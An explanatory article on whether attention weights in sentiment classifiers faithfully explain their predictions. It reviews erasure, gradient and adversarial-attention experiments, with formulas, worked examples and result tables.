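# Attention weights and surface cues in sentiment analysis

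## What is an attention weight, and why do people read it as an explanation?

Sentiment analysis is the use of computers to work out what opinion a text expresses. In its most common form, sentiment classification, a program labels a review as positive or negative, or assigns it a number of stars. Many of the neural networks that do this contain an attention mechanism, which gives each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) a number between 0 and 1, called its attention weight. The weights for one text add up to 1. Researchers often print a review with each token shaded by its weight, and this attention map seems to show the reasons for the label. If "dreadful" is dark and everything else is pale, the review seems to have been labelled negative because of "dreadful".

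Sometimes the darkest token in an attention map is a full stop. A full stop is a surface cue, a property of a text that expresses no sentiment itself. Articles, a word's position and how often it occurs are also surface cues. The classifier may really rely on the full stop, which would be a defect, or it may rely on the words, in which case the map is a poor guide to what it relies on. To tell which is true, we need to know how an attention weight is calculated and what would count as a correct explanation of a prediction.

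Most of the experiments on the question use a handful of review collections:

- The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST): 10,662 single sentences from film reviews, which people rated from very negative to very positive.
- IMDB: 50,000 longer film reviews, all clearly positive or clearly negative. (Some papers use a different IMDB collection, with ratings from 1 to 10.)
- Yelp: reviews of restaurants and other businesses, with one to five stars.
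- Amazon: several million product reviews, also with one to five stars.
- BeerAdvocate: beer reviews with separate scores for aspects such as appearance, smell and taste.

The texts differ a lot in length. In the versions that *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) used, SST sentences averaged 19 tokens and IMDB reviews averaged 179.

### From words to a label

The easiest design to follow is a recurrent network with one attention layer. The tokens of a review are numbered 1 to $T$. The network first looks up each token's vector $x_t$ in a table, so "dull" starts with the same vector in every review. An encoder then turns these vectors into hidden states $h_t$, one per token. The encoder is usually bidirectional, which means one half processes the text from left to right and the other from right to left. Each half updates a running vector at every token, and $h_t$ joins the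 two running vectors at position $t$.

Next, the attention layer gives each hidden state a score. In the version that Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested, the score is

$$s_t = c^\top \tanh(W h_t + b)$$

Training sets the values of $W$, $b$ and $c$, and they stay the same for every review. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, who built an early review classifier of this kind, compare the vector $c$ to a fixed query, "what is the informative word". The softmax function turns the scores into weights, the weights multiply the hidden states, and the sum goes to the output layer:

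$$a_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot r)$$

Here $\theta$ is another learned vector, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the review is positive.

If the three tokens in the review "Lovely film." have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, which add up to 11.11, and the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A one-point difference in score always means a factor of about 2.7 in weight, and no weight reaches zero. Each weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, so adding a fourth token with a score of 0 lowers the weight on "lovely" to 0.61, although its own score is still 2. A weight of 0.05 is therefore ordinary in a 19-token sentence, where an even spread would give each token about that much, but large in a 179-token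 review, where an even spread would give each token about 0.006.

How much does a token's weight tell us about its effect on the output? Because the output layer is linear up to the final squeeze, the sum splits up:

$$\theta \cdot r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \, (\theta \cdot h_t)$$

Position $t$ adds its weight times $\theta \cdot h_t$ to the result, but an attention map displays only the weight. Suppose $\theta \cdot h_t$ is 0.5 at "lovely" and 3 at "film". Then "lovely" adds about 0.3 and "film" about 0.7, even though the weight on "film" is only about a third of the weight on "lovely". Unlike the weight, $\theta \cdot h_t$ can also be negative. A map of "charming but slow" may therefore shade both adjectives equally when one raises the probability and the other lowers it.

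Training adjusts all these numbers to make the correct label more probable. No term in the standard objective concerns which tokens get the weight.

### Hidden states and what they contain

The shading on a word in an attention map shows the weight on the hidden state at that word's position, which can be very different from the word itself. Yang and colleagues designed each hidden state to summarise the whole sentence around its word. In "The script is dull and the acting is worse.", the left-to-right half of the encoder has processed every word by the time it reaches the full stop. If the attention layer puts most of its weight there, the output layer may well receive information about "dull" and "worse" through the full stop's hidden state. For this reason, Serrano and Smith describe their tests as tests of the attention layer's inputs, which the encoder may already have changed beyond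 recognition. They also trained models with no encoder, in which each state holds just one word, and models whose encoder covers only a word's near neighbours.

In a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and the GPT models, the mixing goes further. There is no recurrent network. Every token attends to other tokens (in GPT models, only to itself and those before it), and the network rebuilds each token's hidden state from a weighted sum over them. Several attention heads do this side by side within a layer, each with its own weights, and the next layer repeats the process on the results. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a 20-token review yields 2,880 separate sets of weights, each adding up to 1. There is no single attention map of such a model. Anyone who prints one has picked a head, a layer and a token to look from, or has averaged over them. (Many heads also put much of their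 weight on a fixed token such as the first one, whatever it means; researchers call these tokens attention sinks.)

There is evidence that punctuation can hold the sentiment of a sentence. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is" and found a circuit of nine attention heads that affected the next word. Some of the heads took the sentiment directly from the adjective and the verb. But on their account, two heads in the middle of the network copied sentiment onto the last occurrence of "movie", a neutral noun, and later heads picked it up from there. An attention map of one of those later heads would shade "movie", which would in a sense be correct, because the head does get the sentiment from that position.

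The same team found a single direction in the space of hidden states that separates positive from negative text. On SST, deleting this direction everywhere removed 76% of the model's accuracy above chance, and deleting it only at the commas removed 36%. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports a stronger result for GPT-2, which still did well on a question-answering task when the experimenters set the states of almost all tokens in layers 7 to 11 to zero but kept those at full stops and question marks. Models from the DeepSeek and Gemma families behaved differently, so the result does not hold for all transformers, and none of these experiments tested a small recurrent classifier. They do show that a comma's state can affect a prediction because it holds information from other words. An attention map cannot distinguish this from a case where the comma itself matters.

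### Why the weights look like reasons

People read attention weights as reasons partly because the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, which makes them look like shares of responsibility. The model also computes them in making each prediction, so they take no extra work to get, whereas researchers have to calculate most other explanations afterwards.

Published research encouraged people to read attention weights as explanations. In a much-quoted sentence, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) states that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace quote this as a summary of the common view. The original sentence makes the claim at least for tasks with an alignment between inputs and outputs, such as machine translation or summarisation, but the common view dropped that restriction.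 In translation, each output word has a counterpart in the source text, so one can check whether the weight falls on it, whereas a sentiment label has no such counterpart.

Yang and colleagues wrote that attention improves accuracy in classifying reviews and gives insight into which words contribute to the decision. They also trained a version of their network that weighted everything equally. Compared with that version, attention raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.2% on Yelp 2013, from 47.8% to 49.4% on IMDB and from 62.9% to 63.6% on Amazon. These gains are real but small, which suggests that the hidden states supply most of what the classifier needs even when they are weighted equally.

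Yang and colleagues supported their claim of insight with visualizations. Their maps highlighted "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible". In one restaurant review, the network gave little weight to a sentence about not even liking scallops, which sounds negative by itself but is part of a rave. They also plotted the weights on "good" and found that they were low in one-star reviews and increased with the rating, with the reverse for "bad". This shows that the weights respond to context, which a fixed list of sentiment words would not. However, these demonstrations did not include changing a word or a weight to test whether the predicted rating would change. They also chose to shade each word by its weight multiplied by the square root of its sentence's weight, so that important words would stay visible in unimportant sentences.

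A survey by Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, reprints another example, a hotel review shaded separately for location, cleanliness and service, with the phrases that people considered relevant in bold. This invites the reader to compare the shading with the bold type. The survey treats attention as a partial guide to a network's behaviour, but not a reliable one. Jain and Wallace go further and dispute outright that attention can be read as an explanation, while Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, contest their argument. Despite this dispute, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which deals with legal cases, still offers attention scores over sentences as a useful explanation, though it also tests them by deleting the top-scoring sentences and checking what happens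 to the predictions.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of the confusion comes from treating plausibility and faithfulness as the same thing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the two. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An attention map that highlights "delicious" is immediately plausible, but readers can't tell from the map alone whether it is faithful, because that depends on the network.

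Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions because they learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations, even though every highlight is false. So a user study in which explanations help people does not establish that the explanations are faithful. Approval from judges does not establish it either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, judges who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

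Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They describe how such explanations can hide a model's reliance on race or gender. The stakes are lower in sentiment analysis, but people can be misled in the same way. A map that highlights the adjectives will reassure them about a classifier that actually relies on exclamation marks.

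Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so it will always fail on some input, and it is more useful to ask how often it fails and on what kind of text. An explanation might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. Both the distinction and the idea of degrees are still in use, for example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

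### Gradients and erasure

Testing whether an attention map is faithful requires a separate measure of what the prediction depends on. A part of the input is a predictive feature if changing it changes the prediction. Researchers commonly look for such features in two ways.

Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in a token's vector. If nudging the vector for "dull" moves the probability a lot, "dull" gets a high score. Jain and Wallace calculate it with the attention weights held fixed, so the score reflects only the token's influence through the hidden states. Gradients can miss an important input where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function $f(x)$ that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 thereafter. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero,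 so $x$ gets no credit, even though setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Similarly, once the probability for a gushing review has reached 0.99, every word in it can get a low score.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For text the baseline can be a vector of zeros. For each dimension $i$ of the input,

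$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores always add up to this change, which plain gradients do not guarantee.

Neither score should be treated as the truth about a model. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a rival method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives half to each. They concede that the choice between the two is somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its class with certain desirable properties.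 In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

An erasure test, which is cruder and easier to understand, removes part of the input and checks whether the prediction changes. Li and colleagues deleted words from SST sentences and measured how much the likelihood of the correct label shifted. For their bidirectional network, the most important words were "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful". An exclamation mark also mattered in one sentence, so punctuation is sometimes a predictive feature in an ordinary classifier. Some words had negative importance, meaning that deleting them improved the prediction. One was "bonehead", in a sentence that praised "the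 smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

Serrano and Smith erase hidden states instead of words. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescale the others so that they add up to 1 again, and continue down the ranking until the predicted label flips. In "Lovely film." with weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, erasing the first leaves 0.73 on "film" and 0.27 on the full stop. If the weights rank the states well, the label should flip after few erasures. But the remaining states are unchanged, and the one at "film" may still contain information about "lovely". Similarly, erasing the state at the full stop also removes any information it contains about the rest of the sentence, so it can change the prediction even when deleting the full stop from the text does not.

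Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that erasure can also miss words that matter. If either of two words is enough for the label, deleting one doesn't change the label, and the test wrongly counts the deleted word as useless. Such repetition is common in reviews.

### Two ways to be misled

People who complain that punctuation "misleads" attention may mean that the prediction depends on punctuation when it should depend on the words, or that the attention map gives readers a false idea of what the prediction depends on. Either can happen without the other. The invented reviews below come from two imaginary classifiers. In the upper row's training data, nearly every positive review ended in an exclamation mark, and the classifier learned this pattern. The lower row's training data had no such pattern.

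| | Attention map shows the surface cue | Attention map does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction depends on the surface cue** | "The lead mumbles through every scene!" Labelled positive because of the exclamation mark, which is the darkest token. | "Charming songs, but I walked out after an hour!" Labelled positive because of the exclamation mark; the darkest token is "charming". |
| **Prediction does not depend on it** | "The ending is beautiful." Labelled positive because of "beautiful"; the darkest token is the full stop. | "A dull script, badly acted." Labelled negative because of "dull" and "badly", which are the darkest tokens. |

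In the mumbling lead example, the label is wrong but the map is useful because it shows the fault. The charming songs example is the dangerous one, because the label is wrong for the same reason but the map highlights a plausible reason instead. In the beautiful ending example, the label is right, but a developer who sees the dark full stop may try to repair a classifier that works. The weight may still be in the right place, since the state at the full stop may contain information about "beautiful". The mistake is to treat a weight on that state as a weight on the punctuation mark itself.

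Both questions are matters of degree, and a real classifier may depend a little on exclamation marks and a lot on adjectives. But the two questions need different evidence. The attention map shows how much weight the cue receives. To find out whether the prediction depends on the cue, one has to change the text, for instance by replacing the exclamation mark with a full stop, and run the classifier again.

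## Do the most heavily weighted words drive the sentiment prediction?

If the most heavily weighted words, shown darkest in an attention map, produced the label, other measures of importance should also rank them highest, and moving the weight to other words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested both expectations in 2019 and found that neither held consistently. Other researchers soon objected to how they had measured agreement, how they had moved the weights, and the choice of sentiment as a test case. Nearly all the experiments in this dispute used small recurrent networks of the kind common in 2019, each trained on a single collection of texts, so the numbers below describe that generation of classifiers.

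### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained bidirectional LSTMs, the standard recurrent encoder of the time, with one attention layer on top. They compared each token's attention weight with its gradient attribution and with its leave-one-out score, which is how much the output changes when the token is deleted. With two labels, this score is the change in the predicted probability that the review is positive.

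Each score ranks the tokens of a review, and Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings match:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{T(T-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders, and the denominator is the number of all pairs. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and reversed rankings give −1. These are the averages for film reviews:

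| Rankings compared (negative / positive reviews) | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and gradients, LSTM | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.37 |
| Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Attention and gradients, word-only network | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.66 |

A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank two random tokens from an IMDB review in the same order about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the weights contain some information about importance, but a reader who relies on the order of the shading will often be wrong, at least if the gradient measures importance correctly.

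The last row comes from a network without a recurrent encoder, in which each hidden state depends on only one word. Agreement rises to about 83% of pairs. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder lowers agreement by mixing information from different words. They also found that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by an average of more than 0.2 in $\tau$ across their collections.

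Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* that $\tau$ depends too much on tokens that hardly matter. Suppose a five-token review has attention weights of 0.80, 0.07, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03, and the gradient scores for the same tokens are 0.80, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07. The two heatmaps would look alike, each with one dark token and four pale ones. But the four pale tokens are in reverse order, which makes six of the ten pairs discordant, so $\tau$ is −0.2. In a 179-token review, nearly all the pairs consist of tokens with very little weight.

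Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson correlation instead, which works with the sizes of the scores and therefore depends mostly on the few large ones. In the five-token example it is above 0.99. For ordinary LSTMs, they found average correlations between attention and gradients of 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDB, 0.55 on Yelp and 0.43 on Amazon. With integrated gradients the figures were lower on three of the four collections: 0.62, 0.68 and 0.40 on SST, IMDB and Yelp. (For Amazon the paper prints exactly the same mean and spread under both methods, which may be a copying error.)

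Jain and Wallace anticipated the objection that unimportant tokens merely add noise. They reply that such noise should also spoil the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, as well as the results of the word-only network, and it does neither. I think this reply shows that attention in an LSTM does order the tokens differently from gradients and leave-one-out scores. But the disagreement could still be mainly about tokens with low attention weights, and Jain and Wallace concede that attention may agree well with the other measures about the top few.

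The Pearson figures suggest that this happens on SST and IMDB, where the heavily weighted tokens mostly have large gradients. The defence is much weaker on Yelp and Amazon. Agreement there is moderate even on a measure that favours the heavily weighted tokens, and a correlation of 0.43 corresponds to less than a fifth of the variance. The two groups also trained different networks (Mohankumar and colleagues' LSTM processes text in one direction only), so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap between their results.

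A low correlation between attention weights and attribution scores doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Neely's *A Song of (Dis)agreement* found low agreement between attention and several attribution methods for both LSTMs and transformers. But for the transformer, the attribution methods also disagreed with one another, so they may not be a reliable standard for judging attention.

### Shuffled weights and equal weights

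Shuffling the weights requires no outside measure of importance. Jain and Wallace took a trained network, kept its hidden states fixed, and randomly shuffled its attention weights among the tokens. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output.

One of their examples is a film review by someone who wondered after 15 minutes whether to leave or go to sleep, and who ends up calling the film a waste of time. The network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and "waste" stands out in the attention map. For this review, $\tau$ between attention and gradients was only 0.29, and the median change after shuffling was 0.006. So the network would have called the review negative almost regardless of which words got the large weights. Jain and Wallace found many texts like this, where one token had a large weight and shuffling still made little difference.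 (A likely reason is that an LSTM's hidden states resemble one another, so that any weighted average of them comes out much the same.)

A median can hide the cases where shuffling does matter. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, measured what changes to the weights do to accuracy over a whole test set. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary attention network in percent, and then the change in percentage points:

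| | SST | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attention | 83.4 | 90.7 | 66.7 |
| Equal weights in training and testing | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Equal weights in testing only | −0.8 | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| Shuffled weights in testing only | −1.7 | −5.1 | −7.8 |

On IMDB, shuffling the weights leaves most labels unchanged but makes about one in twenty correct labels wrong. The loss is larger on Yelp, where the network has to pick one of several star ratings. The weights clearly affect predictions in these networks, even though they have no noticeable effect on a review as damning as the "waste" one.

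The second row of the table, by contrast, suggests that a network that never had attention does nearly as well as one with it, as in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter ran the same comparison and got F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.831 with attention and 0.822 with equal weights on SST, and 0.902 and 0.879 on IMDB. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so they dropped two collections of news texts from their later experiments and kept SST as a borderline case.

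This argument has a gap, because a network may use attention even if the task doesn't require it. In the table's IMDB results, a network trained with equal weights scores 0.8 points lower than one trained with attention, while a network that has learned to use attention loses 6.3 points when its weights are made equal. The first result shows that sentiment prediction doesn't require attention, but an explanation of a prediction has to be about the network that made it.

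### Is sentiment an unfair test?

Vashishth and colleagues go further and argue that sentiment analysis is the wrong task in which to look for meaningful attention weights. They compared it with tasks that involve two texts, such as natural language inference, in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, training with equal attention weights reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%. In English–German translation on the Multi30k collection, it reduced the translation score from 31.3 to 20.9.

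Vashishth and colleagues base their explanation on the formula for the score. In a two-text task, a token's score depends on its hidden state and on the other text, so the same word can get a large weight for one question and a small weight for another. In a sentiment classifier, the score $s_t$ depends only on the hidden state $h_t$ and fixed parameters. The network computes a number from a hidden state and then multiplies the same hidden state by it, which engineers call a gate. Vashishth and colleagues show that the attention formula matches a known type of gate with its usual sigmoid replaced by a softmax. They conclude that the weights in single-text tasks are not attention and do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

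The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A hidden state behind a nearly closed gate contributes almost nothing to the sum, whatever the mechanism is called, so knowing which gates are open would still be useful.

The comparison between tasks is also less telling than the numbers suggest. In the two-text classifiers that Vashishth and colleagues describe, only the weighted sum of the first text's hidden states goes to the output layer. The second text can affect the prediction only by affecting the weights. Equal weights therefore cut the second text out of the network entirely, and 33.9% is what one would expect from guessing among three labels. This proves that attention is indispensable in that design. It does not prove that an attention map of the first text would be a faithful explanation, and it tells us little about sentiment beyond what the sentiment results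 already did. (One sentence in the paper puts the average loss in single-text tasks at 0.1%. The paper's own table gives about half a percentage point, so the smaller figure should not be quoted.)

### Very different weights, nearly the same output

Random shuffling might miss the most extreme alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them. For each text, they looked for the attention weights $\tilde a$ that differ as much as possible from the original weights $a$ while leaving the output almost unchanged:

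$$\max_{\tilde a} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde a, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(x, \tilde a),\, \hat y(x, a)\big) \le \epsilon$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities, which for two labels is again the change in the probability of a positive label. For sentiment they set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the distance between two sets of weights. With $m = (a + \tilde a)/2$,

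$$\mathrm{JSD}(\tilde a, a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \tilde a_t \ln\frac{\tilde a_t}{m_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t a_t \ln\frac{a_t}{m_t}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no token has weight in both. The search for alternative weights adjusts them directly and leaves the rest of the network frozen. The full version looks for several alternatives at once and also rewards them for differing from one another.

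In the review "Lovely film.", very different attention weights can give almost the same prediction. The original weights were 0.67 on "lovely", 0.24 on "film" and 0.09 on the full stop. Suppose that $\theta \cdot h_t$, each hidden state's contribution towards a positive label, is 4 at "lovely", 5 at "film" and 4.5 at the full stop. The weighted sum is then about 4.3, and the probability of a positive label is 0.986. Putting all the weight on the full stop raises the sum to 4.5 and the probability to 0.989, a change of only 0.003, although the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two sets of weights is 0.54. If the contribution at the full stop were 0, the same shift in weight would lower the probability to 0.5. A search for different weights that preserve the prediction therefore succeeds when many hidden states contribute in the same direction with similar strength.

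For the "waste" review, Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights that emphasise "was" instead, while the output stayed at 0.01. They point out that the two words cannot both be responsible for the label. In further examples from SST and IMDB, the output changed by 0.005 and 0.004. For many texts, they found alternative weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from the original was close to the maximum. These were only slightly harder to find when the original weights placed a large weight on one token.

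Some of this success may be due to the way the test works. The constraint is loose when a network is as confident as it was about the "waste" review. Any probability between 0 and 0.02 counts as the same output, so the weighted sum, which started at about −4.6, can rise to −3.9 or fall without limit. At a probability of 0.5, it would have to stay within about 0.04 of its starting value. Confident predictions are common on IMDB because it contains only clearly positive and clearly negative reviews.

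Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raise two other objections. First, an average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust and the output is a single number, so it would be surprising if the search found no alternatives. Second, the trained attention layer did not produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace changed the weights independently of that layer, and they admit that their alternatives might be unlikely under it. The search therefore shows that the output layer can give a similar prediction with other weights, but not that the network could have produced those weights.

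### Training a whole network to disagree

To meet these objections, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks as adversaries. Each new network had to imitate the original network's outputs on all reviews while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. For each review, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\tilde y, \hat y) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\tilde a \,\|\, a)$$

where $\tilde y$ and $\tilde a$ are the new network's output and weights, KL is another measure of distance between sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets the reward for distance. With $\lambda$ at 0, the imitators ended up with attention quite close to the original: the average JSD was 0.075 on SST and 0.043 on IMDB. With a suitable reward, the average JSD rose to 0.514 and 0.405. The outputs hardly suffered. They differed from the original's by 0.036 on SST and 0.014 on IMDB, compared with 0.032 and 0.011 when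 there was no reward. F1 was 0.823 and 0.906, about the same as for the original networks.

These results support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests, and Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that such adversaries exist. They object that the original search exaggerated how far attention can move. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's search put all the weight on one token, while the trained adversary still spread it over several. SST was the exception, since the adversary could move its attention almost as far as possible with hardly any change in its predictions.

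But a trained adversary is a different network with different hidden states. It may have learned to collect a sentence's sentiment at other positions, so its unusual attention map could correctly describe what it does. Finding such a network shows that predictions alone do not determine the attention map, although the original map could still be faithful to the original network.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention varies without an adversary by training eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. On SST the attention weights were surprisingly stable, so they are not arbitrary results of training. This doesn't prove that they are faithful, because all eight networks could learn to put their weight on the full stop without relying on it for their predictions.

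Their most informative experiment transfers the weights to a simpler network. They removed the recurrent encoder, so that the new network processed each word separately, and forced it to use fixed weights from elsewhere in both training and testing. If the LSTM's weights pick out words that matter, they should help a network that has only the words. The F1 scores were:

| Weights in the word-only network | SST | IMDB |
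|---|---|---|
| Equal for all tokens | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-only network | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On IMDB, the word-only network does about four points better with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights, which brings it level with the LSTM. On SST, the gain is only about one point. This is the best evidence in the dispute that an ordinary LSTM's weights tend to fall on words that express sentiment. But the LSTM computes its weights after processing the whole review, so they may carry information from the context as well as mark useful words.

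With these settings, the adversarial LSTM had an F1 of 0.905 on IMDB, while the word-only network with the same weights scored 0.700, well below what equal weights achieve. The heavily weighted words were evidently poor guides to the sentiment, but the LSTM's hidden states at those positions were good ones because they also held information from other words. An LSTM can therefore put its attention on unhelpful words and still predict well. Wiegreffe and Pinter had to train a network specially to produce this, and their experiment does not measure how often it happens without such training.

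### Erasing the most heavily weighted states

Serrano and Smith used erasure tests to check only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, the least one could expect of an attention map. Their networks predicted star ratings for Amazon and Yelp reviews and ratings from 1 to 10 for IMDB reviews. Some networks had a single attention layer over all the words of a review. Others followed Yang and colleagues' hierarchical design, and for these Serrano and Smith tested the final layer, which assigns weights to whole sentences.

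They began by erasing one hidden state at a time. Erasing the state with the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing another state chosen at random. In the few cases where it didn't, the two weights were usually close. This is evidence that the weights reflect importance. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4.

The effect on the predicted rating was also modest. In the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, erasing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the rating of 14.4% of IMDB reviews, 10.3% of Amazon reviews and 10.4% of Yelp reviews. Erasing a random other sentence changed 3.6%, 5.4% and 3.4%, respectively. When only one of the two erasures changed the rating, it was that of the most heavily weighted sentence in about 90% of cases on IMDB, 74% on Amazon and 82% on Yelp. Erasing the top sentence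 is therefore more likely to change the rating than erasing a random one, but the rating still stays the same about nine times in ten. Amazon reviews have just over four sentences on average, so even one sentence is a substantial part of the text.

Repetition explains some of it, since any of several sentences making the same complaint may be enough to support the rating. To get around this, Serrano and Smith erased states in order of attention weight, counted how many erasures it took to change the rating, and did the same with other rankings. Repetition raises the count for every ranking, so if another ranking needs fewer erasures, attention has ordered the states poorly. The other rankings were a random order, a gradient, and the gradient multiplied by the attention weight. This gradient, which differs from the one Jain and Wallace used, measures how much the output would change if a state's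 attention weight changed. In a two-label classifier, it is proportional to $\theta \cdot h_t$, the part of each state's contribution that an attention map leaves out.

Erasing by attention weight often did better than erasing in random order, but usually did worse than erasing by gradient. Serrano and Smith tested 16 networks with encoders, 12 of them trained on reviews. In ten of the 16, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the number of texts for which the gradient order needed fewer erasures was at least 1.6 times the number for which the attention order did.

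The rankings also differ among states with more than negligible attention weights. *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (Serrano, 2024), a dissertation that includes the study, shows this by adding up the attention weight of the erased states instead of counting them. Erasing states in gradient order often changed the rating sooner, even though it skipped states with a considerable share of the weight and erased one with much less. Serrano describes the results of later studies, including some on transformers, as "similarly mixed".

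The comparison favours the gradient in one respect. Erasing only the states that support a rating is the quickest way to change it, and attention weights do not distinguish these states from those that oppose it. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they use a strict definition of importance, tied to the predicted label. Attention might do better under a looser definition that counts a state as important if it pushes towards any label.

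Attention also does better when judged only by the top of its ranking. In 14 of the 24 networks, counting those with and without encoders, erasing the state with the largest attention weight changed the prediction more often than erasing the state with the largest gradient. This fits the dispute over correlation measures, in which attention looked much better when the few heavily weighted tokens dominated the comparison. It is therefore safer to use the darkest token as a first guess at the most important word than to read the shading as a ranking of all the words.

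Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second system to pick out a short selection of words from which the classifier could still predict the right label, with accuracy within 5% of what it achieved on full texts. In ordinary LSTMs, these words made up 24% of the tokens on SST and received 35% of the attention. On IMDB they made up 22% and received 47%, on Yelp 17% and 44%, and on Amazon 16% and 35%. Their share of the attention was up to about two and a half times their share of the tokens, but more than half of the attention went to other words on all four collections. Some of those other words may also have been sufficient for the prediction, since reviews are repetitive and the system picks only one selection.

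### The effect of the encoder

In several of Serrano and Smith's tests, at least half of the texts kept their predicted label until all or nearly all of the hidden states were erased, even though the networks chose among five or more labels. A list of several hundred tokens is useless as an explanation because nobody can take it in. Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the test with two labels and also had to erase a large fraction of the states on several datasets.

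Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoder had spread the evidence from a few words over the whole text. Their results for networks with a narrower encoder or none support this. When the encoder covered only a word's near neighbours, the labels changed after far fewer states were erased. Without an encoder, they changed after even fewer. On Amazon, even the least efficient of the four rankings required erasing more than half of the states in only 12.4% of reviews. In these networks, ranking the states by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient or better, although ranking by the product of the two often worked better than either.

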